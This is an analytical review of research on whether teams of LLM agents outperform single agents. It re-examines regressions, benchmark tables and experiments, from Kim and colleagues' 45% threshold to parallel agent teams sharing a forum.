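To find out when a team helps, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, an equation that predicts a system's success rate from 19 measured quantities. Let B be the single agent's score on the task and A the logarithm of one plus the number of agents. Both are in standard deviations from their means. Two terms of the equation produce the threshold:

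0.040A − 0.236AB.

Increasing A by one therefore changes the predicted success rate by 0.040 − 0.236B. This is +0.276 when the baseline is one standard deviation below the mean, so more agents help, and −0.196 when it is one standard deviation above, so they hurt. The change is zero at B = 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17 standard deviations above the mean. Kim and colleagues convert this to an accuracy of about 45%, but the six single-agent averages in the table have a mean of 45.5%, so the formula seems to imply a value two or three points higher.

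The 0.040 coefficient is a larger source of uncertainty. Its 95% interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so it may not be positive. With the other coefficient held at −0.236, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the mean to 0.66 above, or roughly 40% to 55% if a standard deviation is about 15 points. The calculation also assumes that the number of agents can change while everything else in the equation stays fixed. In practice, adding agents also changes overhead and repeated work, which have their own terms.

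### How well the threshold holds up

The 260 results come from six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark aren't independent. A cluster-robust test, which accounts for this by grouping results by benchmark, raises the p-value of the −0.236 interaction from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With only six groups, the test has little power, so the higher p-value doesn't show that the interaction is absent.

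Kim and colleagues nevertheless call capability saturation their most robust result, because the single-agent baseline itself still has a p-value of 0.004. But its coefficient, +0.250, means only that systems score higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher, which would be true even if teams gave the same gain on every task. A shrinking gain would come from the interaction term instead. One related term does pass the test, with a p-value of 0.030. It indicates that designs that let more errors spread do worse when the baseline is high.

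The equation predicts only slightly better than a much simpler one. It explains 37.3% of the variation in success rates on configurations left out of the fit. An equation with only the model's Intelligence Index, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0%, with four parameters instead of 20. The full equation also has the highest, and therefore worst, score of the four versions on AIC, a measure that penalises extra parameters, although Kim and colleagues describe it as the best. Their earlier version, based on 180 configurations on four benchmarks, explained 51.3%, so adding two benchmarks made the fit considerably worse.

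The equation is supposed to be more reliable for choosing a design, and it picked the best one for 87% of the configurations left out of the fit. But on BrowseComp-Plus, it wrongly picked the hybrid design for three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, and predicted a score of 56% for each. The hybrid teams scored 39%, 44% and 40%, while the best designs scored 48% to 50%.

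The 45% rule did much better in a separate check on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. It correctly predicted whether the best of the four team designs would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 model-benchmark pairs. But each score comes from only 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about 20 points, and picking the best of four noisy scores makes an apparent gain more likely. If we use the average of the four designs instead, the rule is right in 13 of the 16 cases: all seven at or above 45%, but only six of the nine below. So the evidence that teams hurt strong agents is better than the evidence that they help weak ones.

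A single threshold also doesn't account for differences between tasks. The single-agent averages on Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench differ by half a point, yet the best team gained 28.2 points on one and 0.6 on the other.

Comparing models on the same benchmark removes the differences between tasks. The gains here are the average of the four team designs minus the single agent, calculated from the scores Kim and colleagues report:

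| Model | Intelligence Index | SWE-bench, single agent | Gain | Terminal-Bench, single agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 59 | 5% | +26.3 | 25% | −1.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 68 | 40% | +3.8 | 30% | −2.5 |
| GPT-5 | 71 | 65% | −5.0 | 30% | +16.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 15% | +15.0 | 15% | −3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 50% | −11.3 | 20% | +3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 70% | −17.5 | 45% | −21.3 |
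| Gemini 3 Flash | 75 | 80% | −7.5 | 60% | −10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 70% | −25.0 | 25% | +5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55 | 75% | −8.8 | 60% | −16.3 |

The gains fall as the single agent's score rises, with a correlation of −0.88 on SWE-bench and −0.64 on Terminal-Bench. Part of this pattern comes from luck, because a lucky single-agent run raises the single-agent score and lowers the measured gain. The Intelligence Index comes from other tests, so this luck doesn't affect it. Its correlation with the gains is −0.03 on SWE-bench and −0.02 on Terminal-Bench.

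Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and the index is a poor way to compare models from different companies. Within the GPT-5 family, the gain fell steadily on SWE-bench as models got stronger, but on Terminal-Bench the strongest model gained most. The gain from using a team therefore seems to depend on how well the model already does the particular task, and its general strength is a weak guide to that. The journal article presents the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle, and these data can't support much more than that.

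### A test with customers

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) applied the rule to customer service, a kind of task Kim and colleagues had not included. They published their plan before the experiment and ran about 7,950 simulated conversations. GPT-5.2 played customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The agent had to follow the company's written policy and leave a database or the customer's device in the right state.

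The single agent was the benchmark's standard agent. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent looked up and changed records, and a policy advisor answered questions about the rules. All three used the same model. A team could write up to four times as many tokens as the 75th-percentile single-agent conversation. Each system attempted 50 tasks three times for each model and company.

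The success rates with the four OpenAI and Google models were:

| Model | Airline: single agent → team | Retail: single agent → team | Telecom: single agent → team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 42.7% → 45.3% | 68.0% → 44.7% | 32.7% → 19.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 74.7% → 58.0% | 76.0% → 48.0% | 77.3% → 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.7% → 62.7% | 77.3% → 41.3% | 34.0% → 12.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7% → 55.3% | 80.0% → 25.3% | 91.3% → 10.7% |

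The precision-weighted mean gain over these 12 combinations was −28 points, with a 95% interval from −44 to −12. Only GPT-5 nano on airline tasks showed no clear loss. A small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-4B, also lost 71 points on telecom tasks.

The 45% rule predicts a gain in the two cases where the single agent was clearly below the threshold, both on telecom tasks, but the teams lost 13.3 and 22.0 points. Counting Qwen, the rule was right in 10 of the 12 cases where the single agent was clearly above or below 45%. Predicting that the single agent always wins would have been right in all 12.

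Running out of tokens caused much of the damage. Conversations that hit the limit account for 74% of the average loss, so Yang and Shi repeated the three cases at or below 45% without a limit:

| Case | Gain with the limit | Gain without it | Median tokens without it, compared with the single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telecom | −22.0 | +0.7 | 5.5 times |
| GPT-5 nano, telecom | −13.3 | −10.0 | 2.6 times |
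| GPT-5 nano, airline | +2.7 | +1.3 | 2.7 times |

With enough tokens, the Flash-Lite team did as well as the single Flash-Lite agent, but no better. The token limit therefore explains the Flash-Lite team's loss, but very little of GPT-5 nano's loss on telecom tasks.

The team also had a serious design flaw. The orchestrator never saw the tool definitions, which only the database agent had. It still had to order changes to the records, and the database agent carried out 25% of those orders exactly as written, when the published plan required 90%. Another 13% of the orders named a tool that didn't exist, and 19% used wrong names for a tool's inputs. The database agent refused or diverted 41%. Yang and Shi built a fix that let the orchestrator see the definitions, and in a trial of 15 conversations the share carried out as written rose to 72%, or 13 of 18 orders. They did not repeat the main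 experiment with the fix. The −28 points therefore came from a team whose orchestrator lacked information it needed, and a better team could lose much less.

Yang and Shi tested whether the extra planning was to blame by giving one agent a similar routine. It planned each step, checked the plan against the policy and then acted, all in one context and with the team's token limit. On telecom tasks, it scored 36.0% with Flash-Lite and 27.3% with GPT-5 nano, while the team scored 12.0% and 19.3%. On airline tasks with GPT-5 nano, both scored 45.3%. Planning alone doesn't explain the teams' losses on telecom. But the single planner could see the tool definitions, so this comparison can't separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of hiding the tool definitions.

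The teams' main purpose was to prevent wrongful changes to records, but such changes caused only 55 of the single agents' 588 failures. The teams made 43 such changes, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Meanwhile, the number of conversations that failed because the agent never made a necessary change rose from 126 to 268.

One result did favour the team. When GPT-4.1 played the airline customers instead of GPT-5.2, the GPT-5 nano team gained 10.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 19.3) over a single agent that scored 37.3%, as the 45% rule predicts. But this was one of many comparisons, and the difference between the results with the two simulated customers was within the range of chance.

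In their main test, Yang and Shi examined whether stronger models gain less from the team. They measured a model's strength by its single-agent score at the other two companies, which avoids the artefact from lucky baselines. The estimated slope was −0.41, so a model that scores 10 points higher elsewhere would gain about 4 points less from the team. But the 95% interval, from −1.51 to +0.68, is consistent with anything from 15 points less to 7 points more. The estimate is imprecise because the same model's results varied widely between companies. The team with Gemini 3 Flash, for example, lost 25 points on airline tasks, 55 on retail and 81 on telecom.

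## Does collaboration itself need a capable model?

Some researchers have found gains only with stronger models and argue that collaboration requires a minimum level of capability. This is plausible because a team member has to explain its own work and judge the work of others, which a single agent can avoid. If they are right, the weakest models may not benefit most from a team, even if strong models have little to gain.

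### From one agent to eight

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested teams of one to eight agents using Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion). Each team consisted of copies of one of these models with different personalities, beliefs and areas of expertise. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, reading the whole conversation so far, and the first agent then wrote the final answer.

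Both small models got worse as the team grew. Li and colleagues report that the large models improved at first but declined once the team became too big. In one transcript, three agents had to find the zeros of x⁵ + 3x³ + x² + 2x modulo 5, where only the remainder after division by 5 counts. The zeros are 0 and 4. The agents checked 0 and 1 correctly, but the agent that checked 2 used a different polynomial, x³ + 2x + 1. None of them noticed the error or checked 3 and 4, and the team answered only 0.

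The evidence for gains in the large models is weak. Each of the six main subjects had only 17 questions, repeated three times, so one question is worth 5.9 points. The test for a benefit is also lenient. A model passes if at least two team sizes match or beat the single agent. If team size made no difference and the eight scores differed only by luck, the single agent would be equally likely to finish anywhere from first to eighth. The model would fail only if the single agent came first or second, so it would have a 75% chance of passing, or more if there were ties.

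In several subjects, Llama 70B did much better with one agent than with eight. Its score fell from 58.8% to 25.5% on formal logic, from 52.9% to 25.5% on abstract algebra, from 56.9% to 27.5% on computer science and from 94.1% to 74.5% on philosophy. Li and colleagues report its best college physics result inconsistently, as 60.8% with four agents in one place and 51.0% with seven in another. The evidence for gains in large models therefore comes mainly from Qwen2.5-72B.

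Larger teams also produce longer conversations, which could explain the decline. To test this, Li and colleagues added filler text so that every team had the same amount to read. Qwen2.5-72B's algebra score still rose from 60.8% with two agents to 72.6% with four, then fell to 64.7% with eight. Length alone doesn't seem to explain the decline, although the fall from four agents to eight is only 4 answers out of 51.

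They cite figures from another paper to show that better-designed teams can beat a single chain of thought. On the 2024 AIME, debate raised Llama 70B from 16.7% to 20.0%, a gain of one problem out of 30, and Qwen2.5-72B from 10.0% to 16.7%, a gain of two. These figures include no small models, so they can't show whether a model needs some minimum capability to benefit from collaboration.

### Teams that design themselves

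In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared six systems that design their own teams of agents against a vote over five chains of thought. Across four standard benchmarks, they found a clear improvement only on 168 mathematics problems from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions, and only with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They infer that there is a "competency floor", below which a model can't handle complex coordination.

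The table gives accuracy on these problems, with the total cost in brackets where it is clear:

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of five | 4.8% ($9) | 13.9% ($4) | 33.9% ($116) | 26.2% ($244) |
| DyLAN | 3.6% ($13) | 9.3% ($2) | 35.5% ($115) | 32.1% |
| MAS-Zero | 3.2% ($250) | 15.8% ($16) | 38.2% ($1,288) | 29.5% |
| MAS-Orchestra | 3.4% ($9) | 9.3% ($2) | 37.6% ($147) | |

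MAS-Zero tries several team designs for each question and picks one answer. With GPT-5, it gained 4.3 points at 11 times the cost of voting. MAS-Orchestra, which uses a trained orchestrator, gained 3.7 points for only 27% more money. The Gemini results come from single runs.

The GPT-4o results are poor evidence that a model must reach some minimum capability before collaboration helps. Voting with GPT-4o solved about eight of the 168 problems, so agents in its teams rarely had a correct answer to pass on. The model may simply be too weak at this kind of mathematics.

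Following one system across all the benchmarks gives a better test. In DyLAN, four agents with different roles discuss a question for up to three rounds, and the system keeps the agents it ranks highest. This table shows its accuracy minus that of the vote, in points:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | −1.6 | +4.2 | −5.0 | +4.2 |
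| HLE mathematics | −1.2 | −4.6 | +1.6 | +6.0 |
| SWE-bench Lite (fixing software) | −2.7 | | −1.1 | +1.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research) | −4.0 | −5.8 | −7.7 | −17.0 |
| Financial reasoning | −3.2 | +6.6 | +4.3 | |

GPT-4o lost accuracy on all five benchmarks, while each of the three stronger models gained on some and lost on others. This is consistent with collaboration needing a model more capable than GPT-4o, but the stronger models are also reasoning models, so the difference could come from their training to reason. Many of the differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. The exceptions on financial reasoning are DyLAN's two gains and a 6.0-point gain for MAS-Orchestra with GPT-5, all of which are statistically significant. Jwalapuram and colleagues also used the best score they had observed for the vote, which makes the teams look slightly worse than they are.

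The agents in these systems often had little to discuss. DyLAN's agents agreed immediately on about 70% of questions with GPT-4o and more than 90% with GPT-5. Another system, AFlow, searches for a good team design, but half of its 14 final designs just ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. A gain or loss from such a system is therefore weak evidence of how well the model collaborates.

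### A team designed by experts

In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit, a human-designed team had the 39.5-point lead on the financial reasoning benchmark, which Jwalapuram and colleagues built to suit a team. Each question lists share prices and trades for two to six investors, and the task is to work out which investor could first have reached a certain profit.

In one example, George has sold 64 Nvidia shares at $184.84 but has not yet bought them. His other trades made $957.00, and 1% of what he spent on them is $526.27. To make 1% overall, the most he can pay per share is the price p for which

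957.00 + 64(184.84 − p) = 526.27 + 0.01 × 64p.

This gives p = $189.67 for George. The same calculation gives $181.82 for Michael and $165.97 for Kevin. Next, we find the first date on which the shares cost no more than each of these amounts. The price was low enough for George on the first day and for Michael three weeks later, but it was never low enough for Kevin, so George wins.

The calculations for different investors don't depend on one another. In the expert design, one agent identifies the investors and the target, others look up the trades and prices, and a third group calculates the price limits. An ordinary program runs the agents for all investors at once and picks the winner.

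| Model | Vote of five | Cost | Expert-designed team | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.1% | $170 | 22.6% | $245 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | $15 | 36.1% | $5 |
| GPT-5 | 57.0% | $478 | 96.5% | $555 |

GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B had similar voting scores, but the team helped only GPT-OSS-120B. A model's single-agent score on a task therefore doesn't fully determine how much it gains from working in a team. Jwalapuram and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's result to persistent errors in looking up and calculating figures. The program handled most of the coordination, so the minimum capability a model needs to benefit from this team seems to be set by the individual steps.

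### Strong and weak models together

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tests coordination more directly. 32 models attempted small mazes alone and with a copy of themselves. A model working alone saw either the full map or two partial maps, each with about half the squares hidden. In a pair, each agent saw only one of the partial maps, and both had to agree on every move. The score measures progress along the shortest route, so a pair that stops two steps from the goal on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

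Nearly all models did worse in pairs than alone, often by a wide margin. Small models trained to imitate larger ones tended to lose the most, while GPT-5 lost very little. Stronger models didn't always do better in pairs, since grok-3-mini outperformed the larger grok-3 there. The test measures how much performance drops when models have to communicate, so it can't show whether a team would help an agent that already has all the information.

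Some pairs failed because they never agreed on how to describe the maze. Two copies of grok-3 used coordinates such as (1, 2), but one meant row 1, column 2 and the other meant column 1, row 2. The start and goal were at (1, 1) and (5, 5), which are the same in both systems, so the agents didn't notice the problem at first.

When Davidson and colleagues paired a stronger model with a weaker one, the pair usually scored no higher than the stronger model did with a copy of itself. The score also depended on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 started and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did. In its opening message, o3 defined a coordinate system, gave the starting position and asked for the missing squares. When gpt-4.1-mini started, o3 partly copied its vaguer style and planned only a few moves ahead.

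A single opening message from o3 substantially raised the scores of two weak agents, even though o3 had seen only half the map. Bringing o3 in after the weak agents had talked for several turns helped less. The weak models therefore struggle partly with setting up the conversation, and a better prompt might fix that.

The weaker model can also limit a team in which one agent gives orders to others. Gaia2, a benchmark of everyday tasks on a simulated phone, has a version in which a main agent can use apps only by sending messages to agents that control them. The team completed 8.5% of tasks with Llama 4 Maverick in every role and 29.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet in every role. The two mixed teams completed 16.2% and 18.3%, so upgrading either role helped, but a strong model in one role didn't make up for a weak one in the other. The published table and text are inconsistent about which mixed team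 had Claude as the main agent, so it's unclear which role benefits more from the stronger model.

### Weaker models that gained

Results from simulated household tasks contradict the idea that models simply need to reach a minimum capability before collaboration helps. In *MECoBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models find objects in an apartment and put them in the right places, such as plates in a dishwasher. A single agent could take 60 steps, while two agents had 30 each and could message each other.

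The largest gains went to Qwen3-VL 32B (21.9 points), GLM-4.6V (12.5) and Qwen3-VL 8B (10.4), none of which completed more than 60% of the tasks alone. Grouping the models by their single-agent success rate gives:

| Single agent's success rate | Models | Average gain from a second agent | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 3 | +4.5 | 0.0 to +10.4 |
| 40% to 70% | 4 | +6.8 | −8.3 to +21.9 |
| Above 70% | 8 | +1.7 | −11.5 to +9.4 |

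The middle group gained most on average, but gains varied much more within groups than between them. With 96 tasks, each success rate has a margin of error of up to 10 points. Liu and colleagues also report two scores for the pair of Qwen3-VL 32B agents, 80.2% and 75.0%, and using the lower one would reduce the gain to 16.7 points.

The gains depended on communication. Without messages, two Qwen3-VL 32B agents succeeded on 58.3% of tasks, the same as one agent. Two 8B agents succeeded on 27% of tasks without messages and 45.8% with messages, compared with 35.4% for one agent. Even the 8B model could therefore coordinate well enough to benefit. However, writing messages raised the number of tokens per step by 39% for the 8B model and 55% for the 32B model, so part of the gain may come from extra reasoning.

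These tasks require little coordination, because the agents can go anywhere and work on different objects. In a harder version, each agent had to stay in certain rooms and hand objects to the other. GLM-4.6V, which had gained 12.5 points from a second agent in the easier version, completed 1% of these tasks, while Gemma 4 31B completed 82.3%. A model may be able to divide up independent work long before it can coordinate handovers.

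### Can there be both a floor and a ceiling?

Working in a team can raise the rate of completed tasks most for models of middling ability, even if it cuts every model's error rate at each step by the same proportion. Suppose a task has 12 steps, all of which must go right, and working in a team halves the chance of an error at each step. If the steps are independent, a single agent that gets each step right with probability q completes the task with probability q¹², and the team with probability ((1 + q)/2)¹².

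| One step right, single agent | One step right, team | Task completed, single agent | Task completed, team | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 0.2% | 6.9% | +6.7 |
| 80% | 90% | 6.9% | 28.2% | +21.4 |
| 90% | 95% | 28.2% | 54.0% | +25.8 |
| 95% | 97.5% | 54.0% | 73.8% | +19.8 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 88.6% | 94.2% | +5.5 |

The weakest model gains little because it still makes a mistake somewhere, and the strongest gains little because it rarely failed in the first place. On a longer task, a more reliable model would gain the most.

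Liu and colleagues report success rates by the number of objects in a task, which makes it possible to check this prediction. Combining their figures for neighbouring numbers of objects gives:

| Objects to place | Qwen3-VL 8B: one agent → two | Gain | Qwen3-VL 32B: one agent → two | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 66.7% → 84.8% | +18.2 | 81.8% → 93.9% | +12.1 |
| 4 or 5 | 28.1% → 43.8% | +15.6 | 53.1% → 81.3% | +28.1 |
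| 6 or 7 | 9.7% → 6.5% | −3.2 | 38.7% → 64.5% | +25.8 |

The smaller model gained most on short tasks and the larger model on longer ones, as predicted. Each row covers only 31 to 33 tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the pattern doesn't fit a fixed threshold such as the 45% Kim and colleagues proposed. The 8B model gained 18 points where it already succeeded two-thirds of the time, and nothing where it succeeded a tenth of the time.

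Collaboration appears to need a capable model partly because a task counts as failed unless every object is in place. On tasks with six or seven objects, two 8B agents placed about 60% of the objects, compared with 46% for one agent, but completed no more tasks. Two copies of Llama 4 Scout also placed more objects than one (54.3% against 46.7%), but their task completion rate stayed at 25.0%. Scoring partial progress would show that these weak models benefit from working in a team.

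Models that collaborate poorly aren't always weak. InternVL3.5 241B completed 83.3% of the household tasks alone but 71.9% with a second agent. In 21.9% of the pair's attempts, both agents tried to grab the same object. When the agents had to hand objects over, they completed only 3.1% of the tasks. The model seems to lack the minimum ability to coordinate that collaboration requires, which its single-agent score would not have predicted.

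Whether a study finds a floor also depends on how it measures ability. Li and colleagues compare models by size, and Jwalapuram and colleagues infer their floor from differences between more and less advanced models, so both use general measures of ability. Davidson and colleagues also measure how well each model does the same kind of task alone, as do Liu and colleagues.

Judging capability by model size and by single-agent performance can lead to opposite conclusions. When Liu and colleagues stopped telling the agents where the objects were, adding a second agent changed the score by 15.6 points for Qwen3-VL 235B, 4.2 for the 32B model and −1.0 for the 8B model. Judged by size, only the largest model seems able to benefit much from a team. But the 235B model completed only 11.5% of these tasks alone, compared with 21.9% for the 32B model, so the weaker of these two at the task gained more.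 An unlucky single-agent run may have made its gain look larger.

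## Where do multi-agent gains persist with strong models?

The best-known case of a team beating a strong single agent is Anthropic's Research feature, which uses a lead agent and parallel subagents. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), Anthropic reported that a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test of research tasks. On one task, naming all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided up the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

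Anthropic did not publish the two scores behind the 90.2% gain. The figure is probably a relative change, so it would fit a rise from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%. In that case, if the highest possible score is 100%, the single agent scored at most 52.6%, so it had a lot of room for improvement.

The team also used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025). On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem. But a single agent might not have been able to use that many tokens, because everything it reads has to fit in one context. Running four single agents on the same question and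 merging their findings with an ordinary program would show how much of the gain depends on having a lead agent.

Anthropic's later advice is more cautious. Coleman (2026), in *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers*, reports that Anthropic warned in a January 2026 guide that most developers don't need several agents, and that using them takes 3 to 10 times as many tokens. panicdev (2026), in *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77*, quotes a passage about developers who spent months on elaborate multi-agent systems, then found that better prompting of a single agent did as well. AI Tech Publishing's *When and How to Use Multi‑Agent LLM Systems* lists the guide's three reasons to use several agents: to keep clutter out of the main context, to run parts of a task in parallel, and to give agents specialised roles.

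Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (April 2026) recommended subagents for side tasks in programming, such as tracing how an existing service handles logins. According to daily.dev's summary, the guide's exceptions include work where each step depends on the last, edits to the same file, and small tasks. By October, Anthropic was telling developers that they can improve quality and reduce cost and delay by using fewer subagents and loading instructions and tools into the main agent only when needed. This advice comes from experience, not controlled experiments. But Anthropic earns more when customers use more tokens, so its advice to use fewer agents is more credible than the opposite advice would be.

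### A hundred agents in ten teams

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that communication helps, because it compares teams with the same number of agents working alone. The researchers divided 100 copies of Qwen3.8-27B into ten teams of ten. Each agent had its own context and computing environment, and worked on the full task for 12 hours (six on one task). Teams had no manager or assigned roles, but teammates shared a forum where they could post results and read one another's posts at any time. The prompt suggested posting clear successes and failures with the exact change and score, and checking the forum before each new experiment.

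The 12 tasks included writing fast code for graphics processors, filling gaps in a formal proof and locating a source of groundwater contamination. A program scored the submissions. Each team received the score of its best submission, and the final result was the highest score among the ten teams. Wang and colleagues compared this with the best result from 100 agents working alone.

Higher scores are better, but the scales differ between tasks:

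| Task | Best of 10 single agents | One team of ten | Best of 100 single agents | Best of ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dabic Gravity Inversion (geophysics) | 21.0 | 22.3 | 33.1 | 34.6 |
| Borden Source Inversion (groundwater) | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Graph Node Classification (machine learning) | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Ad Placement Optimization | 74.5 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Carleson Formalization (formal proof) | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
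| MoE Load Balance (sharing work between processors) | 0.720 | 0.643 | 0.750 | 0.820 |
| Active Learning (choosing training data) | 0.520 | 0.530 | 0.560 | 0.550 |
| Browser Exploit (cybersecurity) | 4.98 | 5.40 | 6.00 | 7.00 |
| KDA Chunk Forward (processor code) | 11.21 | 13.12 | 11.83 | 16.54 |
| Kimi-Linear Decode (processor code) | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |
| SwinMLP BF16 (processor code) | 5.65 | 6.74 | 6.29 | 8.33 |
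| Multiscale Cantilever (structural design) | 11.06 | 11.60 | 11.50 | 11.70 |

With 100 agents, the teams did better on ten of the 12 tasks, and the average gain was 27%. That average falls to 12% without the formal proof task, where the gain was 188%. A team of ten agents beat the best of ten single agents on eight tasks, and the average gain was 10%, or 3% without the formal proof task.

The largest gains are probably not due to luck. On KDA Chunk Forward, eight of the ten teams beat the best of the 100 single agents. The smaller differences are less certain because Wang and colleagues ran only 10 or 11 teams per task, so one unusually good team can decide the result.

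The comparison matches agents and hours but not tokens. Depending on the task, team members used 1.0 to 2.2 times as many tokens as agents working alone. The extra tokens probably explain little of the teams' lead, because the results of agents working alone had almost stopped improving. The first 50 of these agents achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that all 100 achieved.

### Why ten teams beat one large team

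Wang and colleagues explain their results using the mean and spread of the scores. Suppose the scores of single attempts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best of N independent attempts then has an expected score of

μ + σa(N),

where a(N) is the expected highest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100.

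On Graph Node Classification, single agents had a mean score of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7. The measured score was 81.5. Teams had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten should score 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1. The measured score was 95.1. Dividing the agents into teams reduced the benefit of choosing among many attempts, but it raised the average score by much more. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it gets no benefit from choosing.

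The formula also suggests that unequal token use explains only part of the teams' 13.6-point lead on this task. Doubling the number of single agents from 100 to 200 would raise a(N) by 0.24, which would add about 3 points to their best score.

The formula correctly predicted which side would win on nine of the 12 tasks. It did poorly where scores were far from a normal distribution. On KDA Chunk Forward, for example, it predicted a gain of 0.8% from teams, but the measured gain was 39.8%. Most single-agent scores on that task were below a ceiling of about 12, which the teams often exceeded.

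On four tasks, Wang and colleagues compared different ways of dividing 100 agents into teams. Ten teams of ten did best on three tasks. On the fourth, Graph Node Classification, two teams of 50 did best, and both reached the maximum score of 100. Ten teams of ten outscored one team of 100 by 8% to 30% on every task. On two tasks, the team of 100 even scored lower than the best of 100 single agents.

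With budgets of 20 to 50 agents, teams of three to five did better than teams of ten on three tasks. Evidence on very large teams is limited because Wang and colleagues ran teams of 100 only once or twice per task. In these teams, the forum's index showed only the newest 100 titles and any unread posts, so an agent could lose track of earlier findings. A better forum might help large teams.

Scores also kept improving for longer with teams as Wang and colleagues added agents. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra agent raised the average score by 1.27% with teams and 0.64% without. The difference is partly because 20 agents in teams make only two attempts, one per team, while 20 agents without teams make 20. A second attempt improves the best score more than a twentieth does.

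The advantage disappeared when one agent assigned work to the other nine, which could not read each other's messages. On all three tasks where Wang and colleagues show this comparison, these managed teams scored lower than both the forum teams and the single agents at every budget. Workers had to wait for the manager, and discoveries reached other workers only if the manager passed them on. Anthropic's research system also had a lead agent, but its subagents had less need to share discoveries because searches for different companies' board members don't depend on one another.

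### The same teams with a stronger model

Wang and colleagues repeated eight of the tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model. Teams of 100 Qwen3.8-27B agents had beaten single agents on all eight. With DeepSeek, the teams won on three, tied on three and fell behind on two. On the formal proof task, where the Qwen teams had nearly tripled the best single-agent score, single DeepSeek agents scored about one point higher than the teams. On Browser Exploit, the single agents led until both reached the maximum score.

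The teams kept some of their advantage. They won at every budget on Borden Source Inversion and KDA Chunk Forward, although one KDA team scored far above every other run. On SwinMLP BF16, their lead shrank from 11% with 10 agents to 2% with 100. These results fit the pattern in other experiments, where a team adds less once a single agent does well at the task. They also show that a stronger model can still gain from a team when the task remains hard for it.

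Wang and colleagues also compared teams of the cheaper Qwen model with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI. A team of ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. On the formal proof task, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent beat one Qwen team. But eight Qwen teams reached 52.0 for the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, while the best of those five agents was expected to reach 47.9. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores varied little between runs, so additional runs added little.

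At that price, the Qwen teams won on four of eight tasks. Wang and colleagues based Qwen's cost on the processors it used and GPT-5.6 Sol's on OpenAI's list prices, which can include a profit margin. When they used list prices for both, the best Qwen setup matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on six of the eight tasks. Under either method, many cheap agents could sometimes replace a few expensive ones. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents all worked alone, so the comparison doesn't show whether a frontier model would gain from a team.

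### A small team against a larger model

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of small models can match a larger one. An orchestrator could send work to a web searcher, a programmer and a file reader, and it kept a structured memory containing its first analysis of the question and short notes on each step. The single agents could use the same tools directly.

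The models were Qwen3 8B and 32B, with reasoning switched on for the single agent or the orchestrator. GAIA tests the use of tools on everyday questions, and the other benchmarks are GPQA-Diamond, AIME and MuSiQue:

| System | GAIA | GPQA | AIME | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B alone, no tools | 8.5% | 50.0% | 36.7% | 6.0% |
| 8B alone, with tools | 21.8% | 45.5% | 40.0% | 13.0% |
| 8B team | 23.0% | 58.6% | 55.0% | 14.0% |
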